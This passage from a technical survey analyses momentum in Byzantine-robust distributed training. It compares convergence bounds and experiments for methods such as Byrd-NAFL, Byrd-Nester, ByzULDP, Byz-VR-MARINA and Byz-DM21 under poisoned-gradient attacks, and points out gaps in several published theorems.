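| 0.95 | 37.1 | 39 | 5% lower | 6.1 | 6.2 |
| 0.99 | 197 | 199 | 1% lower | 14.0 | 14.1 |

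At $\beta = 0.95$, the setting Xu and colleagues prefer for MNIST, the tuned bound is about six times the bound for plain robust gradient descent. Because the bound falls as $1/\sqrt T$, guaranteeing the same accuracy takes 37 times as many rounds.

Xu and colleagues instead compare the methods at the same undamped step size $\eta'$. Nesterov's momentum at $\beta = 0.95$ then divides the first term by 20 and multiplies the floor by 742. They describe momentum as a second degree of freedom for trading one term against the other, but plain robust descent with a step 20 times as long gives the same reduction in the first term and multiplies the floor by only 20. According to these bounds, for the same reduction in the first term, lengthening the step always raises the floor less than adding momentum does.

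This does not prove that momentum slows training. The factor $\varphi$ arises because the proof allows the aggregates to be biased, with all their errors pointing the same way, as they might under a time-coupled attack. Without attackers, the errors are random and largely cancel, and Liu, Gao and Yin matched the bound of plain stochastic gradient descent for suitably small step sizes.

### Near a stationary point

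The theorem assumes that the expected aggregate points downhill at every model the server reaches. Suppose a model has one parameter, its true gradient is 0.1, and the honest gradients have a standard deviation of 1. If the rule lets through an ALIE shift of 0.25, the expected aggregate is $0.1-0.25 = -0.15$, so the expected step goes uphill and no choice of $\gamma$ satisfies the condition. The same shift would hardly matter if the true gradient were 2. The error the rule lets through depends on the spread of the honest gradients, which stays about the same as the true gradient shrinks.

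With the weaker inequality that Xu and colleagues use in place of the angle condition, any rule with a finite robustness coefficient $\kappa$ and a step size $\eta \le 1/(4L\varphi)$ gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\|\nabla F(x_t)\|^2 \le \frac{4\,(F(x_0)-F^*)}{\eta T} + 4L\varphi\eta\Big(\frac{\sigma^2}{n-f}+\kappa(\sigma^2+\zeta^2)\Big) + 2\kappa(\sigma^2+\zeta^2).$$

No choice of $\eta$ or $\beta$ reduces the last term. With 40% attackers, $\kappa$ is at most 18 for Krum\*, so even when all workers draw from the same data, the bound cannot go below $36\,\sigma^2$. Worker momentum would remove the part of this term that comes from $\sigma^2$.

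Server momentum cannot avoid some floor of this kind. Heavy-ball and Nesterov momentum applied after Krum, a median or the trimmed mean are both permutation-invariant, because $z_t$ depends only on past aggregates, so the 2021 lower bound for permutation-invariant methods applies. The bound does not apply to worker momentum from the second round on, because reshuffling the gradients among workers would then add one worker's gradient to another worker's history.

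The lower bound also shows that the first theorem's assumption cannot hold in general. If it did, a step size proportional to $1/\sqrt T$ would bring the error to zero on problems where no permutation-invariant method can achieve this.

Averaging at the server does not weaken a persistent shift. If every aggregate contains an ALIE shift of $0.25\,\sigma_k$, their damped average contains the same shift. Worker momentum at $\beta = 0.95$, by contrast, would limit attackers who stay within the honest spread to a shift of about $0.04\,\sigma_k$.

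### Where Nesterov's method does accelerate

Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025) characterised the convergence of Nesterov's momentum under robust aggregation in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*. Their paper appeared eight months before the first version of Byrd-NAFL, although Xu and colleagues write that nobody had yet done this. In their algorithm, Byrd-Nester, each worker uploads both a gradient and a running sum. The server aggregates the two sets separately and mixes the results with a weight $\alpha$. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives pure server momentum and $\alpha = 1$ pure worker momentum.

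For strongly convex losses, the version with $\alpha = 0$ has a true speed-up. Let $L/\mu$ be the ratio of the steepest to the gentlest curvature. With

$$\beta = \frac{\sqrt{L/\mu}-1}{\sqrt{L/\mu}+1},$$

the number of rounds grows in proportion to $\sqrt{L/\mu}$, compared with $L/\mu$ for plain gradient descent. At $L/\mu = 100$ this sets $\beta$ to 0.82. The bound on the final gradient norm contains a floor of order $\sqrt{L/\mu}\,\sqrt\kappa\,\zeta$, which is ten times larger in this example than the $\sqrt\kappa\,\zeta$ of their lower bound. Shi and colleagues call the method optimal, which is accurate for the dependence on the target accuracy but not on $L/\mu$.

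Each worker uses a large batch to remove the gradient noise here, because doing so with momentum would require a $\beta$ close to 1. With the trimmed mean, 5 attackers among 25 workers and $L/\mu = 100$, the basic theorem requires about 54,000 examples per worker in every round just to bring the gradient norm (apart from the floor) down to the noise level of a single example. A second version starts with small batches and doubles the batch size at each restart.

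For non-convex losses, Shi and colleagues prove that reaching a gradient norm within $\epsilon$ of the floor can require each worker to compute on the order of

$$L\,(F(x_0)-F^*)\left(\frac{\kappa\sigma^2}{\epsilon^4}+\frac{\sigma^2}{(n-f)\,\epsilon^4}+\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\right)$$

gradients. The bound covers methods in which each worker sends a combination of past gradients with non-negative weights and the server may reuse all its past aggregates. Heavy-ball and Nesterov momentum both belong to this class. Worker momentum already achieves the $1/\epsilon^4$ dependence, so Nesterov's method can improve the constants but not the exponent. Their own near-optimal algorithm for this case adds a quadratic term to the loss to make it strongly convex, solves that problem approximately with server momentum at $\beta = 0.27$, and repeats from the new point.

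### Experiments on identical data

Xu and colleagues tested Byrd-NAFL in three simulated systems: 500 workers training the small image network LeNet-5 on MNIST, 40 workers training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and 20 workers training a small transformer on Sentiment140, a set of tweets labelled by mood. Between 20% and 40% of the workers were Byzantine, and the server used Krum. They tuned each method's step size and momentum factor for test accuracy under the sign-flipping attack and kept those settings for the other attacks.

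Each method in the table uploads one fixed-size vector per round, so the reported upload volumes can be converted into rounds. The table shows how many rounds each method needed to reach 80% of the peak accuracy when all workers drew from the same data. IPM is inner-product manipulation at a scale of 10.

| Data and method | Step size, $\beta$ | No attack | IPM | Label flipping | Sign flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
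| **MNIST, 30% attackers** | | | | | |
| No momentum | 0.01, – | 340 | 320 | 320 | 320 |
| Server heavy-ball | 0.01, 0.95 | 400 | 380 | 380 | 400 |
| Worker heavy-ball | 0.05, 0.9 | 400 | 420 | 420 | 440 |
| Server Nesterov | 0.01, 0.95 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| **CIFAR-10, 20% attackers** | | | | | |
| No momentum | 0.01, – | 3,720 | 3,600 | 4,140 | 4,020 |
| Server heavy-ball | 0.005, 0.9 | 3,720 | 3,480 | 3,840 | 3,960 |
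| Worker heavy-ball | 0.01, 0.9 | 2,520 | 2,340 | 2,880 | 2,040 |
| Server Nesterov | 0.005, 0.95 | 1,380 | 1,320 | 1,560 | 1,440 |

Final accuracies on MNIST were closer together. Byrd-NAFL beat server heavy-ball by 3.1 percentage points under sign flipping with 30% attackers. It had the highest peak accuracy in every CIFAR-10 test, between 64% and 68%. That is low for ResNet-18, probably because Krum keeps only one worker's gradient per round, so 6,000 rounds with batches of 32 images use less data than four passes through the training set. On the tweets, Byrd-NAFL reached 76.9% under sign flipping and 79.5% under inner-product manipulation, while the best other method stayed around 73%.

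Two competing methods that compress their messages or communicate less often uploaded even less than Byrd-NAFL on MNIST, but each failed to reach the target accuracy in several CIFAR-10 tests.

The choice of attacks favoured Krum, which resists inner-product manipulation at a scale of 10 but not at small scales. In a separate test on MNIST, Xu and colleagues ran Byrd-NAFL against ALIE, Min-Max, Min-Sum and another version of inner-product manipulation. Krum withstood Min-Max and Min-Sum but failed under ALIE. Under inner-product manipulation, its accuracy stayed at chance level for about 700 rounds and then reached only about 85%.

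In the MNIST experiments, where at least 30% of workers are attackers, the trimmed mean collapsed under ALIE and inner-product manipulation. Bulyan, whose guarantee requires fewer than 25% attackers, collapsed under the same two attacks and also failed under Min-Max and, late in training, under Min-Sum. Centered clipping was the only rule to reach high accuracy under all four attacks. It is also permutation-invariant, since it treats all workers alike, so the lower bound applies to it, but that bound does not rule out success on a particular problem.

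Xu and colleagues did not test the worker-momentum methods against ALIE, the attack that worker momentum was meant to counter. They applied it only to Byrd-NAFL. An earlier comparison of server and worker momentum by El Mhamdi and colleagues did include ALIE, and its results favoured worker momentum.

### The unexplained gap between Nesterov and heavy-ball

On MNIST, Nesterov's method needed about a quarter as many rounds as server heavy-ball at the same nominal step size and $\beta$. The theory of Xu and colleagues predicts almost no difference. Under their formulas for the effective step, if every aggregate were the same vector, Nesterov's method would lead by a total of $\beta$ times one full step, which is less than one round's progress. The observed lead is about 300 rounds.

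A likely explanation is that the heavy-ball baseline was damped, though this is only an inference. Xu and colleagues define heavy-ball without damping in their theorem and its proof but do not say which form they used in the experiments. Undamped heavy-ball at $\beta = 0.95$ would take steps 20 times as long as plain descent's at the same nominal step size and should be much faster, but heavy-ball was slower in the MNIST tests. Damped heavy-ball would take steps of the same length as plain descent's and lose about 19 rounds while its average builds up. This would explain only part of the observed delay of 60 to 80 rounds.

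Other results do not fit as well. On CIFAR-10, server heavy-ball had half the nominal step size of plain descent and was about as fast. At that step size, damped momentum should have been about half as fast as plain descent, and undamped momentum several times faster. The MNIST result for worker heavy-ball fits even less well. Farhadkhani and colleagues, whose method is one of the sources for this baseline, use damped momentum. Even if the baseline did too, its step would have been five times as long as that of plain descent, yet it took more rounds.

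Running plain robust descent with a step size of 0.2, the effective step of Byrd-NAFL on MNIST, would show whether longer steps alone explain the result, but the search grid ended at 0.1. They may not, since plain descent did better in tuning with a step size of 0.01 than with 0.05 or 0.1. Averaging over time may well help when each aggregate is a single worker's noisy gradient.

The tests of individual settings have the same difficulty. With the nominal step size fixed at 0.01, $\beta = 0.95$ worked best on MNIST. Training was slow at 0.7 and below, oscillated under sign flipping at 0.99 and collapsed at 0.999. The effective steps at 0.95, 0.99 and 0.999 are 0.2, 1 and 10. With $\beta$ fixed at 0.95, training worked best at nominal step sizes between 0.01 and 0.02 and collapsed at 0.05, where the effective step is again 1. Most of the apparent sensitivity to $\beta$ could therefore be sensitivity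 to the effective step.

On the tweets, gradually lowering $\beta$ from 0.95 to 0 made training more stable near the end. This also reduces the effective step size by a factor of 20, much like a learning-rate schedule.

### Unequal data and the choice of placement

Xu and colleagues also made some classes far more common at some workers than at others, and added the mimic attack. On CIFAR-10, server momentum generally did better than worker momentum. Under the mimic attack, Byrd-NAFL led the next-best method by 13.8 points with 20% attackers and by 10.2 points with 30%. With identical data, the worker methods had been more resilient than plain descent and server heavy-ball.

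The MNIST results were less consistent. Worker heavy-ball degraded severely under the mimic attack, but a variant of worker heavy-ball beat Byrd-NAFL under sign flipping with 30% attackers. A variant of server heavy-ball beat Byrd-NAFL under the mimic attack with 40% attackers.

Their explanation is that when data differ, the workers' momenta drift apart and distort the aggregation rule's output. The momenta do settle at different values, but as long as the model moves slowly, plain gradients differ even more because they also carry the full gradient noise. With momentum at the server, the rule receives these more widely spread gradients. Lower noise might still hurt Krum, for example by making it repeatedly select the same unrepresentative worker, but the experiments do not isolate a cause.

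Xu et al. also argue that the guarantees for worker momentum rely on identical data, which is true of the convergence theorems of 2021 and 2022 but not of later ones. Karimireddy et al. and Allouah et al. proved convergence when workers' data differ, up to an error floor set by the heterogeneity. Shi et al. prove it for Byrd-Nester with pure worker momentum, where the final gradient norm is at most $\sqrt{210\,\kappa}\,\zeta$ plus a vanishing error. *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Learning via Compressed Momentum Filtering* (2024) also assumes only bounded heterogeneity, and reaches the best possible order of accuracy even though the workers compress their messages.

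The server-momentum bound includes the term $2\kappa(\sigma^2+\zeta^2)$, which combines heterogeneity with noise that worker momentum avoids. This term is smaller than Allouah and colleagues' floor of $36\kappa\zeta^2$ when $\sigma^2 < 17\zeta^2$, but the constants reflect the proofs more than the algorithms. The clearest advantage of server momentum is practical, since workers need no memory and can miss rounds.

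Shi and colleagues compared Byrd-Nester with plain descent and worker momentum on MNIST images sorted by digit, using nine attacks. For logistic regression with 2 attackers among 10 workers, they recorded each method's highest accuracy under each attack and kept the lowest of the nine. Byrd-Nester did best with most aggregation rules. It also led in most tests on a small neural network with 5 attackers among 30 workers, though worker momentum was competitive there. All three methods used a nominal step size of 0.1, but their effective step sizes may have differed.

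### Server momentum under privacy noise

A published model can reveal information about its training data. Differential privacy limits this by adding enough random noise that the published models would be nearly as likely if one part of the data were different. That part is a single training example in item-level privacy and everything one participant holds in user-level privacy.

Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, use momentum in both places at once. In their algorithm, ByzULDP, each honest worker shortens its gradient to a length of at most $C$, adds it to its own running average $m_{i,t}$ and uploads the average. The server mixes its previous noisy aggregate $\tilde R_{t-1}$ into every message before applying the rule:

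$$M_{i,t} = \beta\tilde R_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,m_{i,t}, \qquad \tilde R_t = A(M_{1,t},\dots,M_{n,t}) + \xi_t, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\tilde R_t.$$

Here $\xi_t$ is Gaussian noise, and the workers' own averages use a separate momentum factor. The previous aggregate is already private, so reusing it causes no further privacy loss. Only the fraction $1-\beta$ of each mixed message depends on the worker's new upload, so replacing one worker's data has a smaller effect on the aggregate. For the trimmed mean with 250 attackers among 1,000 workers, the aggregate changes by at most about $0.0045\,(1-\beta)\,C$. The noise needed to hide this change shrinks by the same factor, $1-\beta$.

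With the trimmed mean, this turns out to be ordinary server momentum. Adding the same vector to all the inputs adds it to the output, and scaling the inputs scales the output, so

$$\tilde R_t = \beta\tilde R_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,A(m_{1,t},\dots,m_{n,t}) + \xi_t.$$

The server could equally add full-strength noise to each aggregate of the $m_{i,t}$ and then apply damped heavy-ball to the noisy results. Krum and both medians have the same property. The shared vector draws the honest messages together, which Xiang and colleagues suggest also helps a rule resist attackers. But it draws the false messages in by the same factor, so none of these rules becomes better at separating the two. Centered clipping with a fixed radius is an exception, because the radius does not shrink with the distances.

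For non-convex losses, they prove a bound with the usual heterogeneity floor, terms that vanish as $1/\sqrt T$ or faster, and a privacy term of order

$$\sqrt{L\,(F(x_0)-F^*)\;\frac{d\,C^2\log(1/\delta_p)}{n^2\epsilon_p^2}\Big(1+\frac fn\Big)},$$

where $\epsilon_p$ and $\delta_p$ set the strength of the privacy guarantee and smaller values are stricter. More rounds do not reduce this term, because the variance of the noise in each round must grow in proportion to the total number of rounds. It falls as more workers join and rises with the number of model parameters $d$. For strongly convex losses their privacy error matches a lower bound, apart from constants and a factor of $L/\mu$. For non-convex losses a gap remains.

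Xiang and colleagues say server momentum is required because the privacy term in their bound otherwise grows without limit as training continues. A growing upper bound does not prove that training fails, but they also found server momentum essential in their experiments with privacy noise. They trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST for 800 rounds, with 250 attackers among 1,000 workers and only two image classes per worker, under ALIE, bit flipping, mimic and inner-product manipulation attacks. Within ByzULDP, only the trimmed mean and centered clipping gave useful accuracy under privacy noise, and the trimmed mean did better. Server momentum also improved robust rules without privacy noise, so a second average at the server can help even when the workers already average.

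DP-BREM, an earlier private method by Gu, Li and Xiong, keeps momentum only at the workers. The server aggregates the workers' running averages with centered clipping, adds noise to the result and updates the model with it, without averaging the noisy aggregates over time. The method provides item-level privacy, and its privacy accounting has to include each example's influence on later messages through the worker's momentum. Xiang and colleagues note that DP-BREM's convergence analysis assumes identically distributed data, whereas their own analysis allows the workers' data to differ.

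## Variance-reduced and double momentum

Worker momentum removes the error floor caused by gradient noise, but the squared gradient norm still falls only as $1/\sqrt T$, so reaching a gradient norm of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ rounds. The rate is limited because the momentum lags behind the model. Correcting the momentum for this lag reduces the number of rounds to the order of $\varepsilon^{-3}$.

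### Correcting the old average

Cutkosky and Orabona (2019), in *Momentum-Based Variance Reduction in Non-Convex SGD*, introduced the correction for training on a single machine, and Tran-Dinh and co-workers found a similar formula independently. Karimireddy and colleagues moved it to the workers and added a robust aggregation rule. Each honest worker keeps a corrected average $d_{i,t}$ and the previous model $x_{t-1}$. One round goes as follows:

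1. The server sends the new model $x_t$.
2. The worker draws a batch and computes its gradient at the new model, $g_{i,t}(x_t)$.
3. It computes the gradient of the same batch at the old model, $g_{i,t}(x_{t-1})$.
4. It adds the difference $g_{i,t}(x_t) - g_{i,t}(x_{t-1})$ to its stored average, which brings the average up to date.
5. It gives the updated average a weight of $\beta$ and the new gradient a weight of $1-\beta$, and uploads the sum.

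Written as one formula, this is

$$d_{i,t} = g_{i,t}(x_t) + \beta\,\big(d_{i,t-1} - g_{i,t}(x_{t-1})\big).$$

The server computes $R_t = A(d_{1,t},\dots,d_{n,t})$ and steps along it as before.

Using the same batch for both gradients cancels most of the noise in their difference. Suppose the loss is $x^2/2$ and a batch gives the gradient $x+u$, where $u$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$. When the model moves from 10 to 9.9, the gradient difference is $(9.9+u)-(10+u) = -0.1$, which is exactly the change in the true gradient. Two separate batches would give $-0.1$ plus noise with variance $2\sigma^2$.

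In most problems the examples have different curvatures, so some noise remains in the difference. To control it, the theory assumes that the gradient of each sample, and not just the average gradient, changes smoothly:

$$\mathbb{E}\|g_{i,t}(x)-g_{i,t}(y)\|^2 \le L^2\|x-y\|^2.$$

This condition is stronger than smoothness of $F$. For example, the loss $|x-s|$ with normally distributed $s$ is smooth when averaged over $s$, but its gradient for a single $s$ jumps from −1 to 1 at $x=s$. If the model moves a short distance $h$, the gradient changes by 2 for a few samples and stays the same for the rest, so the expected squared difference shrinks like $h$ instead of $h^2$. Networks built from piecewise-linear units also have such kinks.

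### From $\varepsilon^{-4}$ to $\varepsilon^{-3}$

The error of the corrected average, $e_t = d_t - \nabla F(x_t)$, follows the recursion

$$e_t = \beta e_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,u_t + \beta\,w_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the noise in the new gradient and $w_t$ is the noise in the difference. In ordinary momentum, the change in the true gradient takes the place of $w_t$, and such changes tend to point the same way for many rounds. The noise $w_t$ has mean zero given the past, so its contributions partly cancel, and the error they cause is only about $\eta L/\sqrt{1-\beta^2}$ times the gradient's length. At $\eta L = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.99$ this is about 7%, compared with 99% for ordinary momentum.

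The corrected average therefore works with $1-\beta$ proportional to $(\eta L)^2$ instead of $\eta L$. The remaining noise variance, which is of order $(1-\beta)\sigma^2$, is then proportional to $\eta^2$ instead of $\eta$. Leaving out constants, the convergence bounds are

$$\text{ordinary:}\quad \frac{1}{\eta T}+\eta, \qquad\qquad \text{corrected:}\quad \frac{1}{\eta T}+\eta^2.$$

The best step sizes are of order $T^{-1/2}$ and $T^{-1/3}$, which give squared gradient norms of order $T^{-1/2}$ and $T^{-2/3}$, respectively. Reaching a gradient norm of $\varepsilon$ therefore takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ and $\varepsilon^{-3}$ rounds.

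For workers with identically distributed data and a $(\delta_{\max},c)$-robust rule, Karimireddy and colleagues prove a bound of order

$$\left(\frac{L\sigma\sqrt{c\,\delta+1/n}}{T}\right)^{2/3}.$$

The full bound also contains the initial excess loss. With the trimmed mean, 5 attackers among 25 workers and $L$ times the initial excess loss equal to $\sigma^2$, the bound on the squared gradient norm falls to $\sigma^2$ in about 2,400 rounds, compared with 5,000 for their theorem on ordinary momentum. Reaching $0.01\,\sigma^2$ takes 2.4 million rounds instead of 49 million. Each round requires two gradients, so reaching $\sigma^2$ takes about as much computation as with ordinary momentum, and the method saves computation only at higher accuracy. Their proof also assumes a first batch of $T$ examples. Cutkosky and Orabona avoid large batches by varying the step size and the momentum factor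 during training.

The correction makes it harder for attackers to pass off their messages as honest because it allows $\beta$ to be closer to 1, which makes the honest messages more alike. At $\eta L = 0.001$, $1-\beta$ is 0.008 in the theorem for ordinary momentum and about 0.0004 in the theorem for corrected momentum. At the same $\beta$ and step size, the correction does not make the honest messages more alike and can push them further apart, because every worker adds its own noise $w_t$.

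Even without attackers, no method that uses stochastic gradients can improve on these exponents. Arjevani and co-workers proved in 2019 that, in the worst case, $\varepsilon^{-4}$ gradients are necessary when only the average loss is smooth, and $\varepsilon^{-3}$ when the samples' gradients are smooth too. At $\delta=0$, Karimireddy and colleagues' result matches this lower bound, as they write, but only in its dependence on $\varepsilon$. The bound is on the number of gradients, and $n$ workers compute $n$ times as many per round as one worker, so it would allow the number of rounds to fall in proportion to $n$, whereas the theorem only shows a fall in proportion to $\sqrt n$.

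### Occasional full gradients

At $\beta=1$, the corrected average would consist only of summed differences, with no new gradient to replace the old noise, and the errors $w_t$ would accumulate. One remedy is to restart occasionally from an exact gradient. *Variance Reduction is an Antidote to Byzantine Workers* (Gorbunov, Horváth and colleagues, 2022) builds a robust method, Byz-VR-MARINA, on this idea. The method requires each worker to hold a fixed set of $m$ examples.

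In every round, the server draws a random bit and announces it. With a small probability $p$, all honest workers compute the gradient over their entire data sets and upload it. Otherwise, each computes the difference between the gradients of one batch at the new and the old model, compresses it and uploads it. The server adds each difference to the previous aggregate $R_{t-1}$ and then applies the aggregation rule. In these rounds, the honest vectors differ only in the added gradient differences, which are small when the step is short.

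On identically distributed data, the number of rounds is of order

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{c\,\delta\, m^2}{b^3}+\frac{m}{b^2 n}}\right)$$

for batches of $b$ examples, without compression. The exponent is lower still because exact gradients are available, but the factor in front grows with the size of the data set. Comparing the terms due to attackers, and leaving out constants, Byz-VR-MARINA needs fewer rounds than momentum-based variance reduction once $\varepsilon/\sigma$ is smaller than $b/m$. If a batch is 1% of a worker's data, the target gradient norm would have to be below 1% of the noise in a single example's gradient. The analysis also does without the usual bound on gradient noise.

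Gorbunov and colleagues recommend a $p$ of at most $b/m$, so that full gradients require no more computation on average than small batches. With 10,000 examples per worker and batches of 100, that is at most one full round in a hundred on average. In a full round, every worker must process all of its data and upload an uncompressed vector before training can continue. The method therefore does not suit workers that receive new data continuously.

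When workers hold different data, a small $p$ also raises the error floor in the theorem. The floor is $24\,c\,\delta\zeta^2/p$, so it is 100 times larger at $p=0.01$ than at $p=1$. The lower bound for any algorithm is of order $\delta\zeta^2$, without the factor of $1/p$.

Gorbunov and colleagues tested the method on a convex problem, logistic regression with the standard two-class data set a9a. Four honest workers and one attacker all had access to the full data. Under label flipping, sign flipping, ALIE and inner-product manipulation, the method's excess loss kept shrinking by a constant factor per round. None of the other methods, including worker momentum, converged as fast.

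### Compressed messages

A model with a million parameters requires each worker to upload a million numbers per round. Compression reduces this. Random sparsification sends $k$ randomly chosen coordinates out of $d$ and multiplies them by $d/k$, which makes the result correct on average but noisy. If $k$ is a tenth of $d$, the added variance is nine times the squared length of the vector. Top-$k$ compression sends the $k$ largest coordinates unchanged. Its error is never larger than the vector itself:

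$$\mathbb{E}\|\mathcal C(v)-v\|^2 \le (1-\alpha)\|v\|^2, \qquad \alpha = k/d.$$

Top-$k$ is biased, however, since a coordinate that always stays small would never be sent.

Error feedback solves this by compressing changes. The worker and the server each keep a copy $\hat m_i$ of the server's estimate of the worker's momentum $m_i$. In each round the worker sends $\mathcal C(m_{i,t}-\hat m_{i,t-1})$, and both add it to their copies. For example, if the momentum stays at (1, 0.5, 0.2) and the worker sends one coordinate per round, a copy that starts at zero becomes (1, 0, 0), then (1, 0.5, 0), and then equals the momentum. The server must store one copy per worker.

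Compression makes honest workers look less alike until the server's copies of their momenta catch up with the actual values. Suppose two workers have momenta (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), at a squared distance of 0.02. If each sends only its largest coordinate, the server holds (1, 0) and (0, 1), at a squared distance of 2. The aggregation rule compares these copies, so attackers can hide in the extra spread just as they do in gradient noise. *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Learning via Compressed Momentum Filtering* bounds the aggregation error by $6\kappa$ times the sum of the average squared compression error, the average squared error of each momentum as an estimate of its worker's true gradient, and the heterogeneity $\zeta^2$.

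The method in that paper, Byz-EF21-SGDM, combines error feedback with ordinary worker momentum, which reduces the first two parts together. Momentum with a large $\beta$ changes little from one round to the next, so there is less to compress. If workers send one coordinate in ten and the movement of the model is ignored, the bound on the squared compression error falls from about $\sigma^2$ at $\beta=0.9$ to $0.003\,\sigma^2$ at $\beta=0.99$. The method needs neither full gradients nor large batches. The leading term in its number of rounds is of order

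$$\left(\kappa+\frac{1}{n-f}\right)\frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^4},$$

which does not contain $\alpha$. Compression appears only in terms that grow more slowly as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the largest of order $\sigma\sqrt{(\kappa+1)/\alpha}\;\varepsilon^{-3}$. For a sufficiently small $\varepsilon$, sending a tenth of the coordinates costs almost no extra rounds.

### Averaging twice

Byz-DM21, which Li and colleagues published in 2026, applies momentum twice before compression. Each worker averages its ordinary momentum $m_{i,t}$ a second time:

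$$u_{i,t} = \beta u_{i,t-1}+(1-\beta)\,m_{i,t}.$$

The worker then sends compressed changes in $u_{i,t}$. A gradient that is $r$ rounds old has the weight $(1-\beta)^2(r+1)\beta^r$, which rises for a while before it falls, whereas ordinary momentum always gives the newest gradient the largest weight. Adding up the squared weights gives a long-run noise variance of

$$\frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}\cdot\frac{1+\beta^2}{(1+\beta)^2}\,\sigma^2.$$

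This is the variance of ordinary momentum multiplied by $(1+\beta^2)/(1+\beta)^2$, which is always below 1 and approaches one half as $\beta$ approaches 1. At $\beta = 0.9$ the variance falls from $0.053\,\sigma^2$ to $0.026\,\sigma^2$. Li and colleagues present this as the intuition for double momentum.

Their comparison keeps $\beta$ fixed, but the second average also doubles the average age of the gradients, from 9 rounds to 18 at $\beta=0.9$. Ordinary momentum reaches an average age of 18 at $\beta = 18/19 \approx 0.947$, where its variance is $0.027\,\sigma^2$, almost the same as with double momentum. For the same average age, the second average therefore removes hardly any more noise than raising $\beta$ would.

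The benefit for compression is larger. New noise enters $u_{i,t}$ with weight $(1-\beta)^2$ instead of $1-\beta$, so the vector to be compressed changes more smoothly. At $\beta=0.9$, the noise in the change of $u_{i,t}$ from one round to the next has a variance of about $0.0003\,\sigma^2$, compared with $0.0028\,\sigma^2$ for ordinary momentum with the same average age. The convergence theorem correspondingly lacks the $\varepsilon^{-3}$ term that compression adds to the number of rounds for Byz-EF21-SGDM, and its largest compression term is of order $\varepsilon^{-8/3}$.

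The leading noise term, however, gets worse. The table lists these terms as the theorems state them, but omits constants, the smoothness of the loss and the initial excess loss. The last column covers the case where there are no attackers and the server uses the plain average, so $\kappa=0$.

| Method | Leading noise term in the number of rounds | At $\kappa=0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Byz-EF21-SGDM | $\big(\kappa+\frac{1}{n-f}\big)\frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^4}$ | $\frac{1}{n-f}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^4}$ |
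| Byz-DM21 | $\sqrt{\kappa+1}\,\big(\kappa+1+\frac{1}{n-f}\big)\frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^4}$ | $\big(1+\frac{1}{n-f}\big)\frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^4}$ |
| Byz-VR-DM21 | $\sqrt{\kappa+1}\,\big(\sqrt{\kappa+1}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-f}}\big)\frac{\sigma}{\varepsilon^3}$ | $\big(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-f}}\big)\frac{\sigma}{\varepsilon^3}$ |

With 25 honest workers and no attackers, the factor is 0.04 for Byz-EF21-SGDM and 1.04 for Byz-DM21. The factor for Byz-DM21 stays above 1 however many workers join. Li and colleagues nevertheless give its rate as $\sigma/\sqrt{(n-f)T}+\sqrt\kappa\,\sigma/\sqrt T$ in Remark 3.2 and conclude that it improves with the number of workers when there are no attackers. This doesn't follow from their theorem, which has $\sqrt{\kappa+1}$ where the remark has $\sqrt\kappa$.

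The rate in the remark may still be correct. Without compression, Byz-DM21 with plain averaging is equivalent to double momentum applied to the average gradient, whose noise variance falls as $1/(n-f)$. The extra 1 probably comes from a step in the proof that bounds each worker's error separately.

### Combining the correction with a second average

Byz-VR-DM21 replaces the first average in Byz-DM21 with the corrected average $d_{i,t}$ and leaves the second average and the compression unchanged. Li and colleagues state that it needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-3}$ rounds, with a floor of order $\kappa\zeta^2$ when workers hold different data. That would extend the faster rate to compressed messages and unequal data.

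The theorem fails as stated, however, because it allows step sizes that are too large for the second average. The corrected average follows the current gradient, but $u_{i,t}$ averages it over past rounds, which brings back the lag. In a simple example with loss $x^2/2$ and no attackers, noise or compression, $d_{i,t}$ always equals $x_t$. With $1-\beta = 0.0001$, the theorem allows a step size of 0.0005. Starting from $x=1$, the model reaches the optimum after about 2,000 rounds, but $u_{i,t}$ still consists mostly of old gradients and pushes the model on to about −1.5. Over a million rounds, the average squared gradient is about 0.021, which exceeds the theorem's bound of 0.001.

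Steps proportional to $1-\beta$, as in the theorem for Byz-DM21, would let the second average keep up, but balancing the terms in the same way then gives $\varepsilon^{-4}$ again. A smaller momentum factor for the second average might resolve this conflict, but Li and colleagues use the same $\beta$ for both. For now, the $\varepsilon^{-3}$ rate with attackers rests on the 2021 theorem of Karimireddy and colleagues, which doesn't cover compression or unequal data.

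### Experiments with 8 attackers among 20 workers

Li and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 5,000 rounds with batches of 64 images. In every method, workers sent a tenth of the coordinates. The three momentum methods used $\beta=0.9$ and top-$k$ compression, while Byz-VR-MARINA and BR-DIANA, an older method that compresses changes in plain gradients, used random sparsification. The table gives the highest test accuracy during training, averaged over three runs, with nearest-neighbour mixing followed by RFA as the aggregator. The inner-product manipulation (IPM) attack used a scale of 0.1.

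| Data and method | ALIE | IPM | Label flipping | Sign flipping | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Evenly split data** | | | | | |
| BR-DIANA | 65.9% | 61.0% | 52.0% | 51.6% | 67.6% |
| Byz-VR-MARINA | 50.8% | 42.9% | 69.0% | 69.6% | 71.1% |
| Byz-EF21-SGDM | 64.1% | 64.9% | 72.8% | 80.1% | 80.9% |
| Byz-DM21 | 63.5% | 64.3% | 66.0% | 78.4% | 80.1% |
| Byz-VR-DM21 | 68.6% | 66.2% | 73.3% | 81.2% | 82.3% |
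| **Very unequal data** | | | | | |
| BR-DIANA | 60.5% | 59.3% | 48.5% | 48.0% | 62.3% |
| Byz-VR-MARINA | 42.8% | 26.8% | 51.7% | 63.1% | 64.2% |
| Byz-EF21-SGDM | 20.2% | 27.4% | 66.1% | 65.3% | 72.6% |
| Byz-DM21 | 55.8% | 55.6% | 57.1% | 68.1% | 75.8% |
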